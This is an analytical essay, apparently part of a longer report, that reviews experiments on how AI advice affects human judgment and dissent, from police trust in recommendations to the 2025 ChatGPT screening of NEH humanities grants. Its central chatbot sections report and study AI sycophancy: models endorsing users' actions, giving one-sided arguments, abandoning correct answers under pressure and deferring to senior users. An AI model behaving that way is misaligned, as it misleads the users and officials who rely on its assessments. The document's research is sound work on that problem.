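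Some of this gap is reasonable. An officer who expects the robbers to take the motorway should also expect a recommendation to wait there to be correct, and the trust scale included the item "gave a correct recommendation". A gap was almost bound to appear, and it wasn't very big. Even recommendations that didn't match officers' expectations scored well above the midpoint of 4. So the article overstates the result when it says that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought".

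The groups also differed in their general trust in technology. Officers who got a matching recommendation without a reason scored just under 0.6 points higher than those who got an unwelcome one without a reason, which is about the same as the gap in their trust in the recommendations. The researchers think the recommendations may have shifted officers' attitudes to technology, and doubt that the imbalance affected their findings much.

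More trust did go with more compliance, but the link was weak. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following a recommendation by about 28%, so the 0.38-point gap would raise an officer's chance of following the AI from 70% to about 72%.

### What officers chose without advice

Officers who follow advice they agree with might have gone to the same place without it. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that gets no recommendation to tell whether the AI changed anything. The published article left that group out, but the master's thesis behind it, *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (Selten, 2021), reports the group's results.

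Officers without advice clearly preferred the expected place in the robbery and the stabbing. In the burglary they split evenly, so there was no shared judgement for the AI to confirm. Across all three scenarios, officers whose AI recommended the expected place, whether or not it gave a reason, chose that place significantly more often than officers without advice. Recommendations of a different place had no significant effect overall.

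This supports selective adherence, with two reservations. First, Selten did not directly test whether the two effects differed, and a significant effect and a non-significant one can be about the same size. Second, the stabbing scenario fits automation bias better. Only 8% of officers without advice chose the less obvious place, but significantly more did so when the AI recommended it without giving a reason.

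Selten also asked officers how certain they were of their choice, from 1 to 100, which bears more directly on a leader who already has a view. Across the three scenarios, the simple average was 51 for officers with no advice, 55 for those with a matching recommendation and 52 for those with an unwelcome one. None of the differences within a scenario was significant.

The rise in confidence after agreement in the symptom-checker experiment would be about 16 points on this scale. Röthlingshöfer's team could detect smaller changes than Selten could, because it asked the same people before and after the advice, while Selten compared different officers, with only about two dozen in each group. The thesis can't rule out a modest boost from agreement, but a jump of 16 points looks unlikely for these officers. They may have started with firmer views, after years of learning where suspects tend to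 go.

All the recommendations came from an AI, so the police experiment can't show whether officers would have trusted a colleague's matching advice just as much.

### Recruiters, bankers and psychologists

A much larger study had somewhat different results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some had an AI designed to be fair and others had a generic one that discriminated, but both groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations.

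The researchers also checked how closely people's choices reflected their own preferences. If an AI gives people permission to act on their prejudices, preferences should influence choices more when people can point to an AI's advice. But preferences had the same influence as when people decided alone. This is probably the best evidence from working professionals against the permission hypothesis, although the study compared AI advice with no advice rather than with human advice.

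The fair AI reduced bias about gender but not about nationality. Selten and colleagues had worried that an unbiased system might never persuade people whose judgement it contradicts, but the gender result suggests that it sometimes can. However, the European Commission's summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

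The result in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) is closer to the police one. Psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when they matched expert judgement. As with the police, this is partly reasonable, because advice that agrees with experts is more likely to be right.

Researchers have found that people sometimes give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm and sometimes less. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites early work in which lay people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a human, a pattern called algorithm appreciation. It describes the influence of algorithms on expert decisions as "real, consequential, and highly contextual". *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without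 justification* (2025) also calls the older evidence mixed, but notes that recent studies increasingly find people use advice to the same extent whether it comes from an AI or a human. The West Point cadets also used advice from both sources to the same extent.

There is reasonable evidence that people accept welcome advice more readily, but little evidence that this tendency is stronger when the advice comes from a machine. A minister who replaces a model with a panel of experts will probably still accept the conclusions that suit them and question the rest.

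## Chatbots that agree with their users

Apart from the scripted symptom checker, the advisers in these experiments gave the same advice whatever the participant believed. A chatbot bases its answer on what the user writes, so a user who mentions their own view can change the advice.

### Where the agreement comes from

Developers usually train a chatbot in three main stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. It then learns from example conversations that pair instructions with good answers. In the last stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like the ones they chose.

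The standard explanation for sycophancy is the last stage of training. People often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them, even when it is wrong. If they choose such answers often enough, training on their choices makes the model more agreeable.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic before preference training as at the end of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of how readily models validate users and accept their assumptions, one model scored 41% after the first stage, 77% after training on example conversations and 74% after preference training.

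This shifts much of the blame to the text and example conversations that developers choose. Human approval may still matter indirectly, since people also decide which example answers are good enough to include. The results may not hold for the much larger commercial models. Batista and Griffiths suggest a more innocent cause that could also contribute: a model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it.

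### How often chatbots side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. This seems to be a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people endorsed 39% of the actions described, and the article's chart labels each model with its difference from that rate. The average difference was 48. If that means percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions, whereas a relative increase of 48% would put them at 58%.

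The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They picked only posts in which the forum had condemned the writer's behavior, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The gap between the models and the forum is less striking because this selection set the human rate at zero, so any model that sometimes disagreed with the forum would have scored higher.

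The rates for personal advice include only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user did. For a typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 answers. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also counted explicit endorsements as a share of all answers. By that measure, two of the 11 models endorsed users less often than people did.

Cheng's team ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the rates don't describe current models. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, which were current in September 2026. They sent each model the same 60 messages, each describing a decision and which way the user was leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant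 trend in this imbalance after 2024.

Longer conversations can be harder for a model. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press each model over five messages. Claude Fable 5.1 failed the sycophancy test 49.2% of the time by default, and 7.3% of the time when instructed to put accuracy first. These figures don't measure how often the model fails in everyday use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and favoured the one that another model had failed, and a single faulty clause counted as a failure.

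Rates from different tests are also hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user phrases a view as a question rather than an assertion. Conlon and Schwardmann gave every model the same messages, so their comparison is better evidence of whether models have improved.

### Feeling more in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that took their side or opposed it. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

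The table shows how much the ratings of people who received agreement differed from those of people who received opposition, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, AI reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted the agreeing model 8 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

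Every participant received either agreement or opposition, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from agreement making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. The researchers considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read neutrality as approval.

The second experiment directly tests the source effect, because participants read the same replies labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. They trusted the supposed human more and rated the advice more highly, but agreement from the AI swayed them about as much, with no significant difference in how right they felt.

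So a chatbot's agreement had no extra authority in this experiment. But chatbots probably increase the amount of agreement users get, since they side with users more often than people do and are available at any hour.

### Whether people thought the chatbot was objective

The 2026 article states that participants "frequently" described the agreeing models as objective, fair or honest, which is too strong. In the preprint, 7% of participants' written comments on the agreeing model mentioned objectivity or fairness, compared with 8% for the opposing model, which is not a significant difference. But the researchers had only asked for general impressions, so more participants may have thought the model objective without writing it down. The similarity between the two figures is more worrying, because participants credited a model instructed to take their side with fairness about as often as one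 instructed to oppose them.

In the experiment with the two labels, Cheng and colleagues also asked participants how objective they considered the adviser. Agreement had a stronger effect on those who considered it more objective. This may mean that apparent objectivity makes agreement more persuasive, or that people who felt vindicated then judged the adviser to be more objective.

The clearest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly because the chatbots presented one-sided facts.

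People may also credit themselves when a chatbot agrees with them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), one participant noticed that a chatbot was starting to agree with him about driverless cars but doubted that its designers had made it do so. "I think I was making good points," he said. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people solve problems with a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Most couldn't tell the two apart, and many who noticed a difference attributed it to how they had written their prompts.

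People can apparently recognise sycophancy when asked to look for it, though. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked people directly how sycophantic a chatbot was, and they rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones, a very large gap. But people may not think to look for sycophancy on their own.

### True examples that support a false guess

A chatbot can mislead a user without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural first guess is that the numbers must rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a chatbot.

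An example with invented numbers shows why the chatbot's choice of sequences matters. Suppose 100 people each think it 60% likely that the numbers must rise by two and 40% likely that any even numbers will do. Sixty tell the chatbot the first guess and 40 tell it the second. The chatbot gives each person a sequence that fits their guess. Suppose also that a fifth of all even-number sequences rise by two.

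All 60 people who stated the false rule see a sequence that rises by two, such as 8-10-12, and so do eight of the others. If these 68 people assume that the chatbot picked the sequence without regard to their guess, Bayes' rule raises their confidence in the false rule from 60% to 88%. The remaining 32 see something like 2-8-14 and drop the false rule. Average confidence in the false rule across all 100 people is still 60%.

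A chatbot that ignored the guesses would have shown 80 of the 100 a sequence that ruled out the false rule. The average belief in that rule would have fallen to 18%.

The proof by Batista and Griffiths works for any numbers. If h is a possible rule and d is a sequence, then:

average new belief in h = sum over all d of [p(d given h) × p(h) ÷ p(d)] × p(d) = p(h)

The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule, and the last p(d) is how often the sequence appears. Because the chatbot takes its sequences from people's own guesses, each sequence appears exactly as often as they expected. The two p(d) terms cancel, so the average belief does not change.

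A user may also make the claim bolder after each confirmation. United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related model in which the chatbot validates each bolder version and the user's confidence grows each time.

The experiment fits the theory fairly well.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
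| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only about five points. Most of the gap between its users and the people given random sequences came from the random group's 56.8-point drop in confidence, a somewhat uncertain figure because 16% of that group never gave a final rating. About 70% of the random group still failed to find the rule, but many had at least learned that their first guess was doubtful. The chatbot's agreement mainly kept people from being corrected, much as MACV's figures seem to have done with Westmoreland.

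Participants who used a fifth version, told to flatter them but given no instructions about sequences, had a discovery rate of 11.8%. Praise therefore did no detectable extra harm, and the choice of examples may matter more than the compliments. But the game was abstract and participants had nothing at stake. All of them used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether a human assistant who picked the same examples would have misled them as much.

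### A chatbot that disagrees

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people debate three policy proposals with a chatbot: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. All the chatbots ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions, while the "objective" persona was instructed to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful. Two other personas were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

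The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly pushed each persona towards a wrong answer.

| Persona | User lost confidence | User changed opinion rating | Correct answers after pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 13.9% | 36.1% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 3.6% | 37.7% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 7.0% | 35.7% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9.7% | 38.9% | 8.7% |

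Assuming the groups were equal in size, users lost confidence in about 21 discussions with the objective persona and about five with the baseline. That difference was significant, but the overall test across the four personas narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. If agreement protects confidence, users of the strongly sycophantic persona should have lost confidence least often, but they lost it more often than users of the baseline.

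Users changed their opinion ratings about equally often with every persona. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between personas. Losing confidence is not necessarily an improvement on questions like these, where reasonable people disagree.

The ratings of the personas are firmer evidence. Participants gave the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. After adjustment for other differences, the objective persona scored 0.78 points below the baseline on respect. It also scored lower than the baseline on satisfaction and trust. The instructions changed each persona's tone as well as how readily it agreed, so participants may have disliked the objective persona's tone more than its disagreement.

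Participants never saw the accuracy scores, so they did not knowingly choose a less accurate assistant. But an official who chose an assistant by how pleasant it was to talk to would probably pass over the persona that stuck to its correct answers most often.

### Agreeable advice can still inform people

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest evidence against the worry, because it compares a sycophantic chatbot with no advice. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to give a stranger and what earnings to predict for a company. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked to a chatbot for a few minutes about some of the decisions and made the others alone.

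On average, 62% of the points the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who received no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate.

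A user who expects a chatbot to be agreeable can discount some of its support and still learn from the 38% of points on the other side. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their original leaning than less frequent users did. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, so that 77% of its points supported the user's view, the two sides no longer moved closer together, but they didn't move apart either.

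The chatbot also made people more confident that they had chosen well. Some of this added confidence was probably justified, since their answers to factual questions had improved. There was no sign that the chatbot made people surer of the side they had first favoured.

Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain's sycophantic personas also scored no better than the baseline. Cheng's experiments found higher ratings for agreement, but they compared it with replies that told people they were wrong. People seem to dislike contradiction more than they enjoy extra flattery, so a company has little to gain from making an already agreeable chatbot even more agreeable.

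### From personal quarrels to government decisions

These participants were ordinary people who worked alone for a few minutes, with no colleague or competing report to consult. A leader usually has other sources. The students in Skitka's experiment sensibly weighed information from a computer and a set of gauges when they saw both, so an intelligence report that contradicts the chatbot should weaken the chatbot's influence if the report reaches the leader.

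The type of question matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly used decisions in which participants had no reputation to protect, and they warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identity. Cheng's team chose ambiguous conflicts in which people might change their minds. A president who has defended a policy for years may be harder to persuade in either direction.

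But predicting whether a foreign government will back down is more like judging a personal quarrel than calculating a tax, because there are two sides and no quick way to check the answer. In Cheng's live chats, the agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. A minister who used such a chatbot to prepare for a negotiation might also hear little about how the other government sees the dispute.

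Leaders may also receive more agreement than other users because of their rank. Pulipaka and colleagues count it as a failure when a model accepts an unsupported claim because the user is senior. In one of their examples, a model accepts a team leader's accusation against a colleague because "as team lead, you know best". The overall failure rate covers seven kinds of sycophancy, so it doesn't show how much seniority matters.

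The problem can be harder to spot when staff use the chatbot on a leader's behalf. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants knew what they had told the chatbot and could see how warmly it responded, which gave them some basis for discounting its support. If an aide asks a chatbot to assess a plan, mentions that the minister favours it and copies the conclusion into a briefing, the minister sees neither the prompt nor the flattering tone and may take the conclusion for an independent assessment.

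## Executives who consulted a chatbot in place of colleagues, and what happens to dissent in groups

A leader who asks only a chatbot has no advisers to dispute its conclusion, unlike a minister who reads that conclusion in a briefing. In 2025 Harvard Business Review reported an experiment with more than 300 managers and executives that compared the two ways of getting advice. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the design and results.

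Participants looked at a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, a chipmaker whose shares had risen steeply with demand for AI, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked with peers |
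|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | +$5.11 | −$2.20 |
| Accuracy of second forecast | Worse than the first | Better than the first |
| Forecasts with decimals | More common | Less common |

The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence. By that measure, consulting the chatbot made executives more confident, and it also made them less accurate. Talking with colleagues had the opposite effects.

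The accuracy result is weaker than it looks because every forecast was about the same stock. If Nvidia's price had jumped that month, the more optimistic group would probably have been more accurate. Decimals are also a rough measure of confidence, and it would have been simpler to ask the executives how sure they were. They may have copied an exact figure from ChatGPT, and people who have just talked a question over may settle on a round number.

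The design also changed two things at once, since the executives who consulted ChatGPT did not discuss the forecast with colleagues. No group did both, and no group reconsidered the forecast alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from ChatGPT and how much from the lack of conversation.

Çelebi's article partly blames "AI authority bias", because many executives were impressed by how detailed and confident the answers were. But nobody received the same answers from a human analyst, so the study didn't test whether the source mattered. The model's own optimism might explain the higher forecasts just as well. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models overestimate how much trends in share prices will continue. The models' forecasts were too optimistic and their ranges too narrow. If that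 happened here, ChatGPT gave the executives a bad argument of its own rather than echoing them, and they had no colleague to point out the flaw.

The peer groups did not necessarily reason better, but conformity happened to help them. According to Çelebi, some people moderated extreme forecasts to avoid looking naive.

### A leader who never asks

Dissent can fail in three ways. A leader may never ask for it, people who disagree may begin to doubt their own view, or they may remain convinced but keep quiet because they expect to lose an argument against a machine.

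In the Nvidia experiment, the researchers stopped the executives from asking their peers. The results suggest what a leader might lose by not asking, but not how often leaders choose not to ask. TechTarget's *AI sycophancy* cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders, in which 60% of executives regularly used AI to support their decisions, though many of them may still consult as many people as before.

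Executives do have a reason to consult fewer colleagues. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a field experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it, so a busy manager could reasonably conclude that the second person was unnecessary. But the experiment didn't measure dissent, and a colleague who adds little to a product idea may still be the one who objects to a bad acquisition.

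A chatbot also gives leaders a private place to try out an argument. A leader whose staff already keep their doubts to themselves may lose little by using one. However, TechTarget cites research by the AI Security Institute which found that models were more sycophantic when users stated a view than when they asked a question, and more so the more certain the user sounded. Leaders who are most certain of their views, and so most need to hear objections, are therefore probably the least likely to get them from a chatbot.

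Asking several chatbots is only a partial substitute for asking colleagues. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people were more accurate on two tasks with three AI advisers than with one, but five brought no further benefit. In most conditions, people became more confident after the advice, however many advisers they had. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions switched more readily when two AIs agreed, and they were right more often when they did. Agreement between machines can therefore be useful evidence, but it is much weaker evidence when the models share a fault, such as relying too heavily on rising share prices.

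No study seems to have followed leaders over time to see whether they consult fewer people once they have a chatbot. Leaders could plausibly hear less dissent this way, and the Nvidia experiment gives some idea of the harm, but nobody knows how often it happens.

### When an AI joins the discussion

If the leader does call a meeting, the people in it might adopt the AI's answer. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) tested this with 215 people in 81 teams. Each team had to choose the best of four candidates for a pilot job. Every member knew some facts the others did not, and the team could identify the best candidate only by combining these facts.

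Some teams had no AI. Others worked with a ChatGPT-based assistant that had all the facts and recommended the right candidate. In the remaining teams, the assistant replaced the third person, had only that person's share of the facts and recommended a wrong candidate. The researchers did not tell the teams how many of the facts the assistant had.

| Team | Chose the right candidate | Share of privately held facts mentioned |
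|---|---|---|
| Three people | 28% | 39% |
| Three people and a fully informed AI | 68% | 79% |
| Two people and a partly informed AI | 29% | 58% |

Teams with an AI brought up more of the relevant facts than teams without one, and their discussions became more intense after they consulted it. Some of the increase must have come from people repeating what the AI told them, but they clearly kept talking.

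The teams did not adopt the AI's advice automatically either. They followed the fully informed AI in 19 of 24 recorded cases and the partly informed one in 9 of 22. They also questioned the partly informed AI more often, which was sensible because its recommendation was wrong. But although the partly informed AI prompted plenty of discussion, teams that rejected its advice mostly fell back on what they had thought before, and 86% chose a candidate whom at least one member had favoured at the start. All eight of these teams that chose the right candidate had a member who had preferred that candidate from the beginning.

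The teams that used AI debated its advice at length and did no better than teams with no AI. A leader who hears such a lively debate might still take it as a sign that the team has tested the conclusion.

*Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) also found little sign that an AI silences people. Teams of two people and an AI took about as many turns as teams of three people. Word counts were less even in the teams with an AI, which fits earlier findings that AI teammates write much more than people do. But people took up one another's ideas more than the AI's.

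An AI can also guide a discussion without giving an answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a similar hiring task. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI that did not know the candidates' ratings summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and acted as devil's advocate. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without AI. Groups with and without AI exchanged about the same number of messages.

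Groups with the AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously, and a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from getting a lone dissenter to vote with two members who were already right. That is useful in a hiring exercise with a known answer, but in a real meeting, where nobody knows the answer, the same tendency towards unanimity could leave a leader unaware that anyone had doubts.

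No participant in these experiments was in charge or had defended a candidate in public. The experiments show that an AI's presence doesn't stop equals from talking, but they don't show that subordinates will contradict a leader whose view the AI supports.

### Doubting one's own view

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often went along with a group that unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer. They may do this because they think the group knows better or because they don't want to stand out. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment to separate these motives.

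Participants considered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of them, they first heard an answer that contradicted what people usually choose. One group heard it on a video call from six actors posing as other participants. A second group heard it from a supposed AI with a synthetic voice, and a third heard the AI add a sentence or two of justification. Participants answered aloud and then in writing on an individual form.

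Among people who faced the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from written ones, compared with 2.6% among those who faced an AI that gave reasons and 0.8% among those who faced one that gave only its verdict. People moved towards the AI's answers more when it gave reasons, and about as much as others moved towards the human majority's answers.

Venerina's team concludes that people outwardly went along with the human group but were actually persuaded by the AI's reasons. One participant explained why they felt less pressure from the machine: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." If the researchers are right, an AI weakens dissent mainly by making people doubt themselves. Leaders could find this self-doubt harder to notice than fear, because the doubter would no longer raise the objection even in private.

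The comparison isn't quite fair, though. The actors gave no reasons, and they might have persuaded people just as well if they had. Participants who heard the AI also had no group of peers to please, so they had less reason to say one thing and write another. The article's account of its conformity score is also hard to follow, because it counts closeness to the control group's answers as conformity, although the scripted answers were meant to contradict that group. The gap between spoken and written answers doesn't depend on that score.

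*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) provides some further evidence of self-doubt. In 2022, 72 students at Heidelberg University took a quiz, then retook it after seeing three bots' answers. On factual questions, their rate of switching to the bots' answer was 63 percentage points higher than their rate of switching away from it. Students who had done worse in the first round conformed more, as we would expect if they were unsure of their answers.

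On economic policy, the students moved 23% of the way towards the bots' position. They moved about as far when the bots took a more extreme version of the student's own view as when the bots opposed it, so an adviser who agrees in stronger terms can also shift people's views. But the bots had names and faces, and 90% of the students didn't mention that the other players were bots when later describing them. Some of the shift may have been ordinary conformity to what felt like other people.

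### Expecting to lose the argument

An analyst who is sure that a machine is wrong may still see no point in saying so. The closest evidence comes from *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025), in which 1,445 online workers classified simple images. The workers could do the task perfectly without help, yet a substantial share followed an AI's wrong recommendations, partly because they were uncomfortable disagreeing with it.

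An earlier version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), reports that 1,085 of these or similar online workers followed clearly wrong recommendations on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. They were also more likely to follow an algorithm than a human who gave identical advice. Most of the experiments on advice found little or no such source effect.

Discomfort differs slightly from expecting to lose, however. Online workers depend on whoever set the task, and they may have assumed that this person trusted the algorithm. If so, they were deferring to an employer as much as to a machine. A subordinate may do the same when a leader has already praised an AI's conclusion. The workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had serious consequences, so people who advise on war or large investments may be more willing to object.

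Other studies suggest that machines exert little social pressure. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), an AI agent sent people private messages about how much they were speaking in meetings. The messages didn't change their behaviour, and the researchers thought this was probably because people felt little pressure from an AI. Participants in a study in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) found it safer to criticise an AI's output than a colleague's. The output was "a bit off", which gave them something to criticise, as a polished analysis might not.

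People may feel more pressure as the systems improve. In *The New Social Image* (2026), when a highly competent AI took the initiative, participants often saw it as dominant or boss-like and felt that it overshadowed the human team lead. This does not show that anyone withheld an objection as a result. So far, there is reasonable evidence that people doubt themselves when a machine disagrees with them, but much less that they expect to lose an argument with it.

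### Citing a machine against a superior

A machine could also strengthen dissent. A junior analyst whose own opinion carries little weight might cite a model's output that contradicts the boss's view. The online workers in Liel and Zalmanson's experiments gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's, so citing the output might sometimes be more persuasive.

No experiment seems to have tested what happens when a subordinate openly cites a machine's result against a superior. The closest is *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). It used 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and gave the juniors a different preference from the seniors. The seniors would later decide whether the junior got a bonus. The groups discussed whom to promote or which contractor to hire, and about 80%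 of their decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In some groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments. In others, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Discussion | Felt safe to speak | Overall experience |
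|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.25 | 3.79 |
| AI posted its own counterarguments | 4.08 | 4.92 |
| AI also passed on the junior's views | 3.17 | 2.92 |

The researchers expected the private channel to protect juniors, but juniors who had it felt less safe and less influential. They sent about as many messages as before, and somewhat longer ones. Like Sam Adams at the CIA, they voiced their objections but lost influence. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

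Each AI condition had only about a dozen juniors, so the size of these differences is uncertain. The seniors also had a fairly good reason to discount the AI. It intervened after every eight messages, whether or not their case was sound, so its objections were little evidence that they were wrong.

An analyst who openly presents a model's forecast that contradicts the boss would be in a better position if the model could just as easily have supported the boss. The boss would still want to know how the analyst worded the question. If the model is sycophantic, the boss can reword it and may get the opposite answer.

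## ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants of 2025

Outsiders rarely find out how officials word their questions to a chatbot, but a lawsuit over American humanities grants forced the government to hand over the prompt, the answers and many of the related emails.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that has funded scholars, museums and archives since 1965. In early April 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up in January to cut spending, cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million in total. Scholarly societies and authors sued. The judge, Colleen McMahon (2026), describes what happened in detail in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

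### The policy before the prompt

On his first day in office, Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a broad term for efforts to include groups that institutions have often shut out. The NEH's staff reviewed every grant since Joe Biden became president in January 2021, and rated each one high, medium, low or "N/A" for how far it promoted DEI or other causes that Trump's orders opposed.

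In March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government. Before they met the NEH's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years. About $322 million of the money was unspent, and Cavanaugh noted that it could "presumably be clawed back".

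So DOGE was already looking for grants to cancel on a large scale when Fox turned to ChatGPT.

### What Fox asked

The staff had rated 1,162 grants N/A. Fox gave ChatGPT the description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) quotes his testimony that he wanted "to pull out anything related to DEI".

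ChatGPT received only the short description of each grant in the NEH's spreadsheet, not the application or the experts' reviews. Fox and Cavanaugh did not read those either. Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and later said he was unsure how it understood the term.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a project to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes DEI. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that ChatGPT even flagged a grant to replace a museum's heating and air-conditioning system. It answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but no for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas, because the programme "focuses on veterans".

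Fox ended up with a spreadsheet of 1,057 grants marked as DEI. ChatGPT flagged fewer than that, because the total includes every grant the staff had rated low, medium or high. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, about 400 grants were flagged by neither the staff nor ChatGPT. Those 400 must have been among the 1,162 that the staff rated N/A, so ChatGPT seems to have flagged the other 760 or so, about two-thirds of the grants Fox asked it about.

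### How the question shaped the answer

The staff had judged whether a grant promoted DEI. Fox asked ChatGPT whether it related to DEI, a much broader question. A history of racial segregation relates to DEI whatever it argues, and so does a book attacking DEI programmes. So the staff's N/A and ChatGPT's yes could both be correct for the same grant, but DOGE treated a yes as grounds for cancelling the grant.

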